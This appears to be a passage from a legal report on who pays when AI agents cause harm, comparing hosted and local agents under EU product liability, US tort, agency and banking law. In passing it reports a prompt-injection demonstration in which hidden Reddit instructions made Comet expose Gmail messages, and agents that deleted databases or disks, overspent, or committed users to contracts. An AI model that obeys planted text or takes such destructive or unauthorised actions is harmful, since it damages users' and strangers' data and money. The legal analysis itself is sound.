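A provider can follow this advice and keep most of its control. It can still choose the model, train it and generate every instruction, while the user's laptop sends the requests. Under the CFAA, the user then becomes the person who entered the website, even though the user may understand less than the provider about what the agent is doing.

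The law firms' advice to route the work through the user's device may lower a provider's risk of a hacking claim, but it can also make accidents worse for the user. An agent in a browser that shares the user's logins can act in any account open there. Educated Guesswork describes a demonstration in which hidden instructions on a Reddit page led Comet to expose email from a user's Gmail account. A hosted agent on an isolated virtual machine, with access to only one shop, could not have reached the Gmail account.

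## When must the maker pay for a defective agent?

Computer-access law can keep an agent out of a system or punish whoever sent it, but a person whose files an agent has destroyed usually wants money. Under product liability law, they can get it without proving that the maker was careless, as long as the product was defective and the defect caused a kind of damage the law covers. A new EU law makes clear that an agent is a product whether it runs on a server or on a laptop. But it doesn't cover the loss of business data or purely financial losses, which make up much of the known damage from agents.

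### The new EU law

The EU has replaced its 1985 product liability rules with the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024), which each member state must implement through national law. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the old rules still govern products supplied before that date. Read literally, neither covers a product first supplied on 9 December. Austria's draft law closes this gap by covering products supplied after 8 December.

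Several countries will probably miss the deadline. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October 2026, and the government published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* ("New product liability") by Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian app developer. He found that Austria's government had not sent parliament a bill as of 4 December. Croatia and Lithuania had adopted laws by the summer, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, and LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025, since updated) adds Hungary. Reed Smith also counted twelve countries with draft legislation, including Germany, and seven that had taken only initial steps, including France and Ireland.

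If a country is late in putting the directive into national law, an injured person there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the person may have a claim against the state for the delay.

With a few exceptions, the directive forbids countries from giving more or less protection than it does. LexBlog nevertheless reports that national differences are emerging, including over compensation for non-material damage such as distress.

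The starting date is harder to apply to agents already on sale. EU product rules usually treat each item separately, so the new rules would probably cover a copy of an agent downloaded in 2027, even if the version is older. It is less clear what counts as an item when thousands of people use one hosted service. In either case, the new rules would apply after a "substantial modification", broadly one that changes what the product does in a way its maker had not foreseen and makes it more dangerous. An update or an AI system's own learning can be such a modification. Giving an existing chatbot control of the user's computer might qualify, but a routine bug fix would not.

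### Who can claim, and against whom

The directive's definition of "product" now includes software, which lawyers used to disagree about. Under its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret the binding articles, it makes no difference whether the software is stored on a device or reached through the cloud. Claude Code is therefore a product both on a laptop and in a cloud session. A free plan also counts if a company supplies it as part of its business, but the directive has an exemption for open-source programs that people write or give away non-commercially. That exemption may cover OpenClaw.

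Individuals can claim compensation from the maker, but companies can't, however small they are. A claimant doesn't need a contract with the maker, so a stranger whose private files an agent deletes has the same right as the user.

The manufacturer is whoever develops the product or puts their own name on it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a business selling an agent under its own brand is therefore liable even without fault, even if another company built the technology. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim against the company that imported the product or represents the manufacturer in the EU. Anthropic's Irish company, which contracts with some European users, might count as the importer of Claude Code.

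A business that only uses an agent is not its manufacturer. Januschewsky gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT, and thinks the same is true of his own use of tools he has built for himself. He is probably right about the tax adviser, but his own tools are a less certain case, because the directive's definition of manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use, and "putting into service" includes a product's first use in a business. An airline that built an agent on a rented model and let it work on passengers' devices could be a manufacturer without selling a copy.

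### How long the maker stays in control

Where an agent runs starts to matter after the maker has supplied it. Makers of ordinary goods can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they supplied the product. A software maker can't use this defence for software, updates or connected services that are still within the "manufacturer's control". The maker has control if it can supply updates, or if it supplies, authorises or consents to a component or a change.

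Suppose a user installs Claude Code in January 2027. In March an automatic update makes the agent treat "tidy this folder" as permission to delete the folder, and in April it deletes one. Anthropic would be responsible even though the defect didn't exist when the user installed the program. It would be equally responsible if it had made the same change to its cloud sessions.

A company that releases a model as a file and can't update the copies people have downloaded loses control much sooner. But this helps the company less than one might expect, because the file doesn't change. A tendency to delete the wrong things was probably there from the start, and the maker can't argue that it arose later.

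Control matters more for the development-risk defence. A maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while the maker controlled the product. Suppose a hosted agent and a downloaded one are both released in January 2027, researchers discover a new way to trick agents in June, and an attacker uses it against both in September. The hosted agent's maker still had control in June, when the weakness became discoverable. The downloaded agent's maker may have lost control in January, so it has a much better chance with this defence.

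Countries that already deny makers the development-risk defence can keep that rule. A country can now remove the defence only for specific categories of product, and only where the public interest justifies it. The German bill kept the defence except for genetic engineering products, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*.

Users of local agents can also turn updates off. A maker isn't liable for the lack of a safety update if it supplied one and the owner didn't install it. If the injured person is the owner and negligently failed to install the update, a court can reduce or refuse compensation. The user of a hosted agent can't lose compensation this way, because the provider installs the updates. A maker that shipped its agent with automatic updates switched off would find it harder to blame the user.

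### Models, connectors and other components

The directive covers a "related service", meaning a digital service without which a product couldn't perform one of its functions, though it doesn't cover services as such. The European Parliament and Council give the example of live traffic data for a navigation system. Claude Code on a laptop can't choose any action without the model on Anthropic's servers, so the model fits the definition even more easily than traffic data does. A related service is a component of the product, and Anthropic supplies this one itself, so Anthropic can't argue that it sold only the program on the laptop and that the mistake happened elsewhere.

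When the harness and the model come from different companies, both can be liable. If a private user of Cursor loses files because Anthropic's model was defective, Cursor is liable because it built the model into its product, and Anthropic is liable because it made the model. Anthropic would escape liability if it proved that the defect came from Cursor's design, such as a harness that ran every command without a check, or from Cursor's instructions to Anthropic.

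Users often add components of their own. According to the recitals, a maker doesn't consent to an outside component merely by making the connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or not prohibiting it. If a user connects Claude Code to a calendar service with a bug that erases appointments, Anthropic is not responsible for the bug, but it would be if it presented the calendar service as part of Claude Code. Anthropic reviews the connectors in its directory before listing them, which is more than making a connection possible, but it's arguable whether that amounts to authorising them.

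A maker can still be liable for how its own agent reacts to somebody else's tool. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with it. Prompt injection through web pages and connected mailboxes is well known, so a maker would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable.

The directive may not cover a downloaded model. It lists AI systems as software but doesn't mention AI models, and it excludes mere information. The developer of an open-weight model could argue that a file of trained parameters is information, or only an ingredient of an AI system. An injured person could reply that the file is useful only because a computer runs it. If a company sells an agent with that model built in, the person can avoid the argument by claiming against that company.

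### The rules applied to the four arrangements

The table covers cases where companies supply the harness and the model commercially. Its entries are inferences from the directive, and courts have not yet tested them.

| Arrangement | Who answers for a defective harness | Who answers for a defective model | How long control lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted agent | Provider | Provider; also the model's maker if that is another company | While the provider runs the service |
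| Local agent with a remote model | Harness maker | Harness maker, if it supplies or authorises the model; also the model's maker | While the harness maker can send updates and the model company runs the model |
| Fully local agent | Harness maker | Harness maker, if it supplies the model with the agent; also the model's maker, if the file is a product | While each maker can send updates; possibly only until download for a model file |
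| Self-hosted agent using a remote model | Harness maker | Model's maker; also the harness maker, if it supplies or authorises the model | As for a local agent with a remote model |

A cloud company that only rents out the server that a self-hosted agent runs on is normally not the agent's manufacturer. It would be the manufacturer if it sold a ready-made agent under its own name.

### When is an agent defective?

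A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is "entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The test concerns the safety of people and their property, and courts apply the expectations of the public at large. An agent that erases a user's photographs while installing a printer is plausibly defective, but one that writes bad code or books a mediocre hotel may only be a poor product.

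Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. This seems to rule out the defence that nobody at the company chose the command that deleted the files. The injured person must still prove the defect, although courts can presume one in some cases, such as an obvious malfunction.

A wrong deletion might not always prove a defect. People know that language models make mistakes, so a maker could argue that the public doesn't expect perfection. But people may still expect an agent to check before doing something irreversible, or to stay inside the folder it was given. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* ("New product liability law"), expects that what counts as a software defect will become clear only when courts start deciding cases.

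Courts consider a product's instructions and labels, but a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Anthropic's warning that actions may contain errors is therefore not a sufficient defense to a claim that Claude Code should have had a safer default.

Makers must also allow for foreseeable carelessness. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a machine operator whose concentration lapses. Anthropic has acknowledged that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated permission requests, so a claimant could argue that a design is defective if it depends on users reading every request. A user who switched off Codex's protections with the "dangerously-bypass" option has a weaker claim.

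Safety features affect how much safety people expect from a product. When a product exists to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm does, its failure to do so counts towards finding it defective. A guardrail sold separately to block destructive commands is closely comparable to a smoke alarm. If the guardrail is part of a coding agent, the better argument is probably that the company advertised it and users relied on it. Releasing a safer version later doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective, so a maker can improve its agent without conceding a claim.

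### Shared blame and contract terms

When two companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover the full amount from either of them. A private user of Cursor with a €2,000 claim could sue Cursor alone and wouldn't have to work out how much of the fault lay in the model. Cursor could then try to recover a share from Anthropic under national law. (A small software company can avoid such a demand if the company that builds its software into a larger product has agreed to waive it.)

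The maker of a defective agent owes the same compensation even if an attacker helped cause the harm, for example by planting instructions on a web page that the agent then followed.

The injured person's own fault can reduce their compensation. This affects users of local agents most, because they have more settings to get wrong. A court might reduce the compensation of someone who switched off the sandbox and every approval. But if the same agent deletes a stranger's files and was defective, the stranger gets full compensation from the maker despite the user's carelessness. The maker may be able to recover part of it from the user under national law.

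Under the directive, contract terms can't exclude or limit what a maker owes an injured person, and national law can't cap it. The $120 or $240 limits in consumer contracts would therefore not apply to such a claim. The new rules also drop a €500 deduction from claims for property damage, as Januschewsky notes, which matters when a typical loss is a few hundred euros' worth of files.

It is less clear whether the ban on limiting liability covers the indemnity that individual subscribers owe Anthropic. If Anthropic used the indemnity to recover compensation it had just paid a subscriber, it would be limiting its liability indirectly, and the ban should prevent that. If a stranger had won the claim, the ban might not apply, because the stranger would already have been paid. The subscriber would then have to rely on consumer law to challenge the indemnity.

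An injured person normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation usually ends ten years after the maker supplied the product, and a substantial modification restarts that period.

### A wiped laptop

Suppose a freelance designer in Germany installs a commercial agent on her laptop in 2027 and asks it to free up some space. A defect makes it erase the whole disk, which held three folders:

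- family photographs, which a technician can recover for €600
- designs for clients, which would cost €3,000 to recreate
- scanned receipts for both her household budget and her business accounts, which would cost €400 to replace

The directive covers the destruction of data only if the data are "not used for professional purposes". Only the photographs meet this condition, so she can claim €600 of her €4,000 loss. The recitals exclude data with any professional use, which rules out the client designs and also the receipts, even though the receipts have a private use too.

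The rule for physical property is more generous, since it excludes only things used exclusively for work. She uses her laptop for both work and private life, so if the agent had also damaged the laptop itself, say by corrupting its startup software, she could claim for the repair but not for the lost receipts.

She may not even get the €600. If her photographs are also in an online album, she can download them for free and has no material loss. The same is true if a company restores them for her, as Railway restored PocketOS's data. The directive thus gives makers a reason to help users recover their data, because they don't have to pay for files they restore.

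If nobody can recover the photographs, she could receive almost nothing, compared with €600 if a technician can restore them. The photographs have no market price, and her loss is mainly sentimental. The directive leaves compensation for non-material loss to national law, and the German bill left it to general civil law, which mostly reserves such payments for injuries to the person.

The outcome could also depend on how the technician charges. If one price covers the whole disk, a court has to decide how much of that price relates to the photographs, and the directive leaves that calculation to national law too.

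The same rules would apply to a hosted agent, but this kind of accident is less likely when the agent works on a copy. The agent could still cause the same loss through a connector to the designer's online photo storage.

### When the loss is only money

The directive doesn't cover pure economic loss, which is lost money that doesn't result from injury to a person or damage to property. It also doesn't cover privacy breaches or discrimination. ActuIA applies this to JPMorgan, whose clients bear the losses its AI agent causes, and notes that the directive makes sellers of agents pay for harm to people but not for lost money.

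Few of the known incidents would have led to compensation even if the directive had applied. PocketOS is a company, and both its database and Jason Lemkin's records were for professional use. Sebastian Heyneman's loss was a debt for a sponsorship at Davos, and the gym customer in Melbourne lost a place in a queue. The person whose drive Antigravity reportedly wiped might have had a claim for any private files on it. Summer Yue might have had one for private emails, unless OpenClaw is exempt as open-source software.

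People can still claim for excluded losses under other laws, usually by proving fault or a breach of contract. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025 (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026, *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* ["Liability for defective AI systems"]). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament disagree about reviving the idea.

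### Is software a product in the United States?

The United States has no equivalent of the directive. Product liability is mostly state law, and courts have developed much of it case by case. Many courts start from the definition in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under that definition, a product is tangible personal property distributed commercially, but other things can count if their distribution and use are similar enough.

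Software fits this definition awkwardly. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit decided a case in which readers had become seriously ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. It held that the ideas in the book were not a product, but suggested that software might be one. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another federal appeals court held that an algorithm that helped New Jersey judges decide whom to release before trial was not a product under the state's law, because it was neither commercially distributed nor similar to tangible property.

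The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to characters on the Character.AI service, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss most of her case. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the app was defective.

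A federal judge in California had made a similar distinction in November 2023, in litigation over whether social media harms young people. She examined each feature separately, asking whether it worked more like a physical object or more like an idea, and declined to decide whether a whole platform was a product. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who also died by suicide, used the design-defect theory in their August 2025 lawsuit against OpenAI.

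The distinction between design and expression should help people harmed by agents. A chatbot's maker can argue that almost any harmful reply is speech. An agent's maker would find it harder to argue that about a command that erases a disk, and harder still about a missing confirmation step.

None of these rulings depended on whether the software was hosted or installed. Judge Conway treated Character.AI as a product even though it was a hosted service that people reached through an app or a website. The distinction is more familiar in contract law, where courts have often treated a purchased copy of a program as goods but have been less willing to treat hosted software that way. A provider could similarly argue in a product liability case that an agent on its servers is a service rather than a product. *Garcia* gives some reason to doubt that this argument would succeed, but a trial judge's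 early ruling doesn't bind other courts.

### Strict liability or negligence?

Even if an agent is a product, the injured person has to show that it was defective. Most claims about agents would concern the design, since every user gets the same one. Courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the design's dangers against its benefits, and many states require the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. California accepts either test. Under its risk-utility test, once the injured person has shown that the design caused the harm, the maker must show that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers.

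For an agent that deletes files, an alternative design is easy to describe. The maker could have had the agent move them to a recycle bin for a few days, at little cost and with little loss of usefulness. It is much harder to show that training the model differently would have prevented a particular mistake without making the agent worse at other tasks. Claims about the harness therefore look easier to win than claims about the model.

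Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts applying current law are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Injured people would then have to show that a company was negligent in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its system. He thinks negligence would be harder to prove while standards of reasonable care are still forming, but that negligence law can push companies to test better, as it has in computer security.

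Others are more optimistic about existing law. Ryan Clarkson argues that consumer-protection and product liability law can address much of the harm agents cause, though he has a professional interest in that view because his firm sues AI companies. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share. She also thinks courts can sometimes infer fault from what happened without examining the model, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. Neither predicts that courts will adopt strict liability for agents in general.

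Usefulness alone doesn't seem a strong reason to exempt AI, because cars are useful and their makers are strictly liable for defects. Calo has a stronger argument if the worry is that courts will hesitate to apply strict liability to something as intangible as a model's decision. Strict liability and negligence may also differ less in practice than they seem to. A court that asks whether a safer design was reasonable is applying much the same test as in a negligence case, but to the product instead of the company's conduct.

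### The economic loss rule

American tort law also often excludes purely financial losses, under the economic loss rule. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a case about faulty ship turbines, the US Supreme Court held that a buyer can't use product liability to recover when a product damages only itself, because the buyer could have bargained for a better warranty. The decision concerned maritime law, but most states follow a similar rule for products. The rule doesn't bar claims for injury to people or damage to other property.

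A related rule limits claims by strangers. After a gas leak near Los Angeles forced thousands of residents to leave, local businesses sued the gas company for lost sales. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected their negligence claims because they had suffered neither injury nor property damage. The court worried that if it allowed such claims, it would have no clear place to stop.

The rental companies that relied on PocketOS would face the same problem if they sued Cursor or Anthropic. No contract capped what they could claim, but they mainly lost bookings and working time. Unless they could show that the deleted records were their property, a court would probably treat the loss as purely economic. Courts make exceptions, for example where the defendant's work was specifically meant to benefit the person who suffered the loss, but that exception fits a general coding agent poorly.

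Much therefore depends on whether data count as property, and American courts have answered differently in different settings. New York's highest court held in 2007 that people can sue over the wrongful taking of electronic records much as they can over paper ones. A California appeals court held in 2003 that losing a database was not a "direct physical loss" under an insurance policy. Neither was a product liability case, so each is only indirect evidence of how a court would decide one.

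If the designer lived in California, she wouldn't have to separate her photographs from her client files, because US law has no general rule against compensating people for business data. But she would have to persuade the court that the agent was a product, that its design was defective and that her files were property. The contract could also limit her claim. The *Restatement* bars sellers from using disclaimers to defeat product liability claims for harm to people, but not for lost files. Even if she won a claim for $4,000, the cap in her provider's terms might reduce what she received.

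## When does the person or business running the agent have to pay?

Many people who lose business data or money have no claim against the maker under product liability law, so they may sue whoever was running the agent. Since the provider's terms give a stranger no claim, the stranger usually has to prove that the user was careless. Users can also owe money because their agent dealt with customers, agreed to a contract or made a payment for them.

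### Careless permissions and supervision

Under California law, as summarised by the state's Senate Judiciary Committee, people are liable for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill", except to the extent that the injured person's own carelessness contributed. Other states have similar rules. The injured person has to show that the user owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that this caused a kind of harm the user could have foreseen. Claims for purely financial losses face the same obstacles as in product liability.

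A well-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank. Judge Learned Hand wrote that leaving out a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss.

Suppose a consultant lets an agent work on a drive that holds a client's only copy of a $50,000 database, and the agent has a 1 in 500 chance of deleting it. The expected loss is $100. Moving the database out of the agent's reach takes two minutes, so not doing it would be careless. Reading every command for a week would cost far more than $100, so the consultant wouldn't have to do that. Nobody reliably knows the real chance of deletion, but the comparison suggests that a court would expect backups and narrow permissions before it expected constant supervision.

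Andrew Selbst, a law professor, argued in 2020 that negligence law is poorly suited to users of AI, partly because they can't predict an AI's particular errors or catch them in time. His objection is stronger against a duty to supervise than against a duty to limit access, because a user can know that agents sometimes delete files without knowing which file an agent will wrongly delete.

A court would probably expect more care from someone who runs an agent on their own laptop than from someone who uses a hosted agent, because the laptop user sets nearly all of the agent's limits. If that user switched off every safeguard and the agent then damaged someone else's data, switching them off would be strong evidence of carelessness. The user of a hosted agent can truthfully say that the provider set many of the limits and that they couldn't see some of the agent's actions until it had finished.

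That answer has limits, because users of hosted agents still choose the task and the accounts they connect. A business that gives a hosted agent full access to its clients' live records can't use its inability to watch the agent as an excuse, because that was a reason to give the agent less access.

Courts will probably expect more from businesses than from private users. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to consider how a company chose its supplier, tested and monitored the agent, and responded to incidents. It also warns that the standard will change, so supervision that seems reasonable now may later look negligent.

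Users who sue for their own losses can also recover less, or nothing, if they were careless. Most US states reduce a claimant's compensation by their share of the fault, and many deny it entirely once that share reaches 50% or 51%. In four states and Washington, DC, any fault by the claimant usually defeats the claim.

### Is the agent like an employee or a contractor?

An employer has to pay for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If courts extended this rule to AI agents, a business that gave its agent sensible permissions and supervised it well would still have to pay. But the rule applies to people, and under the American Law Institute's summary of agency law, a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it. An American court would therefore be more likely to ask whether the user was careless.

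A hosted agent also resembles a contractor. People who hire a removal company don't normally pay for its driver's accidents, because the company controls how its staff do the work. The user of a hosted agent could argue that the provider controls how the agent works in much the same way. No court appears to have accepted this argument for an AI agent, and a provider would reply that it sold a tool rather than a service. A person running a downloaded model on their own machine couldn't make this argument, because no provider is running the agent for them.

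French law comes closer to making control the test. Under article 1242 of the Civil Code, people are liable, even without fault, for damage caused by things in their keeping, which means things they use, direct and control. French courts have sometimes divided this liability, holding the maker responsible for a product's internal structure and the user responsible for how they handled it. Under that approach, the provider of a hosted agent would bear a larger share of the liability than the maker of a downloaded one. It isn't settled whether software counts as a thing under article 1242.

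### Agents that deal with customers

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is the best-known ruling against a business over its own AI tool. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after the trip, and Air Canada refused to pay.

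Air Canada suggested to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in February 2024. It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website and found that it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt received 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to 812.02.

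Frankfurt Kurnit reads the ruling as a sign that companies won't be able to disclaim responsibility for AI tools they choose to deploy. That seems right for what a company's chatbot tells customers. But the tribunal's decisions don't bind courts. This case also concerned a careless statement, so the tribunal didn't decide whether a careful business must pay, whether the chatbot's supplier was liable, or what happens when an agent deletes a stranger's data.

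Moffatt's claim did not depend on where the chatbot ran. A customer sees the airline's website and has no reason to know whose servers generate the answers. The business may be able to recover the money from its supplier, but only as far as their contract allows.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the supplier of hiring software, not the employers that used it. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, alleges that more than 100 employers using Workday's software rejected him and that its screening tools discriminate. Federal discrimination laws cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let his main claims proceed on that basis because, if his allegations were true, employers had delegated a traditional part of hiring, rejecting candidates, to Workday. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to go ahead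 on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

These rulings didn't decide whether Workday's tools discriminate, and they don't release the employers from liability. They interpret the word "agent" in discrimination laws, so they only indirectly help someone suing over a wiped disk. Workday, the company, is the defendant that might have to pay as an agent, although Frankfurt Kurnit describes the tools themselves as functioning as the employer's agent.

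The reasoning fits hosted agents best, because Workday allegedly screened applicants as a continuing service to employers. A company that publishes a screening model but doesn't process applications looks more like a seller of spreadsheet software. If an employer runs that model on its own machines, the employer might be the only realistic defendant.

### Contracts the agent makes

Sebastian Heyneman's agent committed him to a 24,000-franc sponsorship while he slept. Courts could decide whether a promise like that binds the user by borrowing from the law of agency, which has three ways to connect a principal to a deal:

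- Actual authority comes from what the user told the agent to do, including through settings, and from what the task or past practice implies.
- Apparent authority exists if the other side reasonably believes, because of something the user did, that the agent may make the deal.
- Ratification happens when the user learns of an unauthorised deal and knowingly takes its benefits.

Heyneman had asked the agent for a speaking slot or meetings. Under American rules he could argue that this didn't authorise it to spend more than he could pay. The organisers could reply that he had let the agent negotiate on his behalf, and their argument would be stronger if the agent had written from his own email account. If he had then used the sponsor's privileges, he would probably have ratified the deal.

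Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, a user can be bound by a contract their software makes even if nobody read the contract or reviewed what the software did. The Act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's software, but it probably doesn't let them undo mistakes made by their own software.

Consumers in the EU have a simpler remedy for many bad purchases, because they can cancel most online orders within 14 days without giving a reason. Exceptions include hotel rooms and event tickets for a fixed date, both things people ask agents to book. The United States has no such general right.

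For contracts, whose account the agent uses matters more than where it runs. A shop that receives an order through the user's account has the same case against the user whether the agent ran in a data centre or on a laptop. If the provider instead placed the order through its own account, as Amazon alleges Perplexity's earlier shopping tool did, the shop might have a contract with the provider.

### Money moved with the user's login

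On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on an earnings call that the bank was blocking outside agents from customers' accounts because letting them in was "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan" (Hong, *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*, 2026). He also warned that responsibility for misuse could shift to customers who give agents access, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jamie Dimon warns AI agents accessing bank accounts shift liability to customers* (2026).

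Bank of America also emailed customers asking them not to share passwords with AI assistants, and said they could be responsible for what follows, subject to consumer protection law (Keverenge 2026, *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords*). Wells Fargo changed its contract on 24 November. The clause treats an agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you" (quoted in Faisal 2026, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*). Colliander (2026) notes in *Bankerna* ("The banks") that the banks are building their own AI assistants, which gives them a commercial reason to discourage outside ones.

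For American consumers, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its rules, known as Regulation E, determine who bears the loss. If a thief uses a stolen login, the customer normally loses at most $50 if they report the theft within two business days, or $500 if they report it later but within 60 days of the bank statement. Carelessness with a password doesn't raise these limits.

Customers lose this protection if they gave their login to whoever made the transfer, unless they had told the bank that this person no longer had permission. The official commentary on Regulation E gives the example of a relative or colleague who goes beyond what the customer allowed, in which case the customer bears the whole loss. An agent that pays $2,000 when the customer told it to pay a $200 bill is in much the same position.

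Arguing that an agent isn't a "person" under Regulation E does little to help the customer. If a fully local agent is merely a tool, the customer made the transfer. If the provider of a hosted agent made it, the provider did so with a login the customer had given it. So in the ordinary case, where an agent makes a mistake, Dimon's warning describes the law as it already stood.

The case is harder when a criminal plants instructions that make the agent send money. In 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, took the view that customers haven't "furnished" a login if a fraudster tricked them into revealing it. The agent's user could similarly argue that they never gave the criminal access, but the bank would reply that they willingly gave the agent access.

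Wells Fargo's clause can't settle that dispute, because consumers can't sign away their rights under the Act. The clause may have more effect on business accounts, which the Act doesn't cover. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that regulators are examining how banks assign liability for agents. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect the issue to reach the courts.

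Under the EU's Payment Services Directive of 2015, a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to pay up to €50 if a thief used their login, and the whole loss if they were grossly negligent in protecting it. A payment counts as authorised only if the customer consented in the way agreed with the bank. Online payments generally need two forms of identification. A customer who approves a €2,000 payment on their phone has consented to it, even if their agent got the amount wrong.

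| What happened to a consumer's account | Who probably bears the loss in the US | Who probably bears the loss in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen login | Bank, above $50 or $500, if the customer reports it in time | Bank, above €50, unless the customer was grossly negligent |
| An agent with the login pays ten times the bill | Customer | Customer, if they approved the payment; otherwise unsettled |
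| An agent pays again after the customer told the bank to block it | Bank | Bank |
| Planted text makes the agent pay a criminal | Unsettled | Unsettled; customer, if giving the agent the login was grossly negligent |

EU law also allows licensed payment services to start payments for customers. If a service makes a payment the customer didn't authorise, the bank refunds the customer and recovers the money from the service. Customers are therefore better protected when an agent works through a licensed service than when it has the customer's password. According to Hong, the German bank Scalable Capital limits the risk by requiring customers to approve each trade that ChatGPT, Claude or Grok prepares, and by not letting the assistants make payments or withdrawals.

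Banks also have trouble telling an agent's mistake from a customer's change of mind. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised, as a conference panel discussed in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The problem is probably worst with local agents, because a payment from the customer's own logged-in browser looks like any other. How often agents overspend is unknown. Axios reported that some agents had exceeded customers' instructions, but Reuters couldn't immediately verify this, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

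### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, a user sued in California over harm allegedly caused by an agent has not been allowed to argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The rule is in section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which AB 316 added, and it applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI.

Assemblywoman Maggy Krell wrote the bill with chatbots in mind and cited cases in which AI had led children to self-harm or suicide. But the section's definition of AI includes systems whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments", which easily covers an agent that deletes files. It doesn't distinguish between hosted and local agents. A private person who runs an agent is a user, and someone who rewrites an open-source harness has arguably also modified the agent.

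AB 316 doesn't make anyone automatically liable. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The claimant must still prove negligence or another ground for the claim, and defendants can still deny that they were careless. Defendants can also produce evidence about causation and foreseeability. According to the summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws, they can also produce evidence about the fault of other people or companies.

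Suppose Andrew Bird's agent had cancelled a stranger's gym booking in California. Bird couldn't defend himself by saying that the agent decided to do it. He could argue that no reasonable person would expect a request about a waiting list to lead to an intrusion, and that the gym's software should have checked who was cancelling. Much of the same evidence would support both defenses, so courts will have to separate arguments about foreseeability, which are allowed, from arguments about the agent's autonomy, which aren't.

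Srinivasan, a law student writing for a Berkeley technology law journal, says AB 316 doesn't specify which company loses the defence when one company's agent passes work to agents from two others. Read literally, though, AB 316 denies the defence to all three, since each developed or used AI, but it has no rule for dividing the loss among them. Srinivasan suggests several, including a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible.

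### Where jurors put the AI's share of the blame

In many American cases a jury would divide the fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, tested what people do with the AI's share when the AI can't be a defendant. They had 199 US residents with university degrees, recruited through the research website Prolific, each judge two of four invented accidents.

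Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that developed and supplied the AI, and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI isn't a legal person and divided the fault again among the other three. In a third round, they learned how the law turns fault into money and could revise their answers while a calculator showed the amounts.

In the data-loss scenario, two business owners share a rented server. Mr V, who sells electronics, manages it but has ignored two emails recommending backups and clear labels. Mr U, who owns a restaurant, gives an AI system the password and asks it to fix his slow website, without mentioning Mr V's data. The server is full, so the AI deletes orders more than a week old without asking. Most of the deleted orders belong to Mr V, who loses $100,000.

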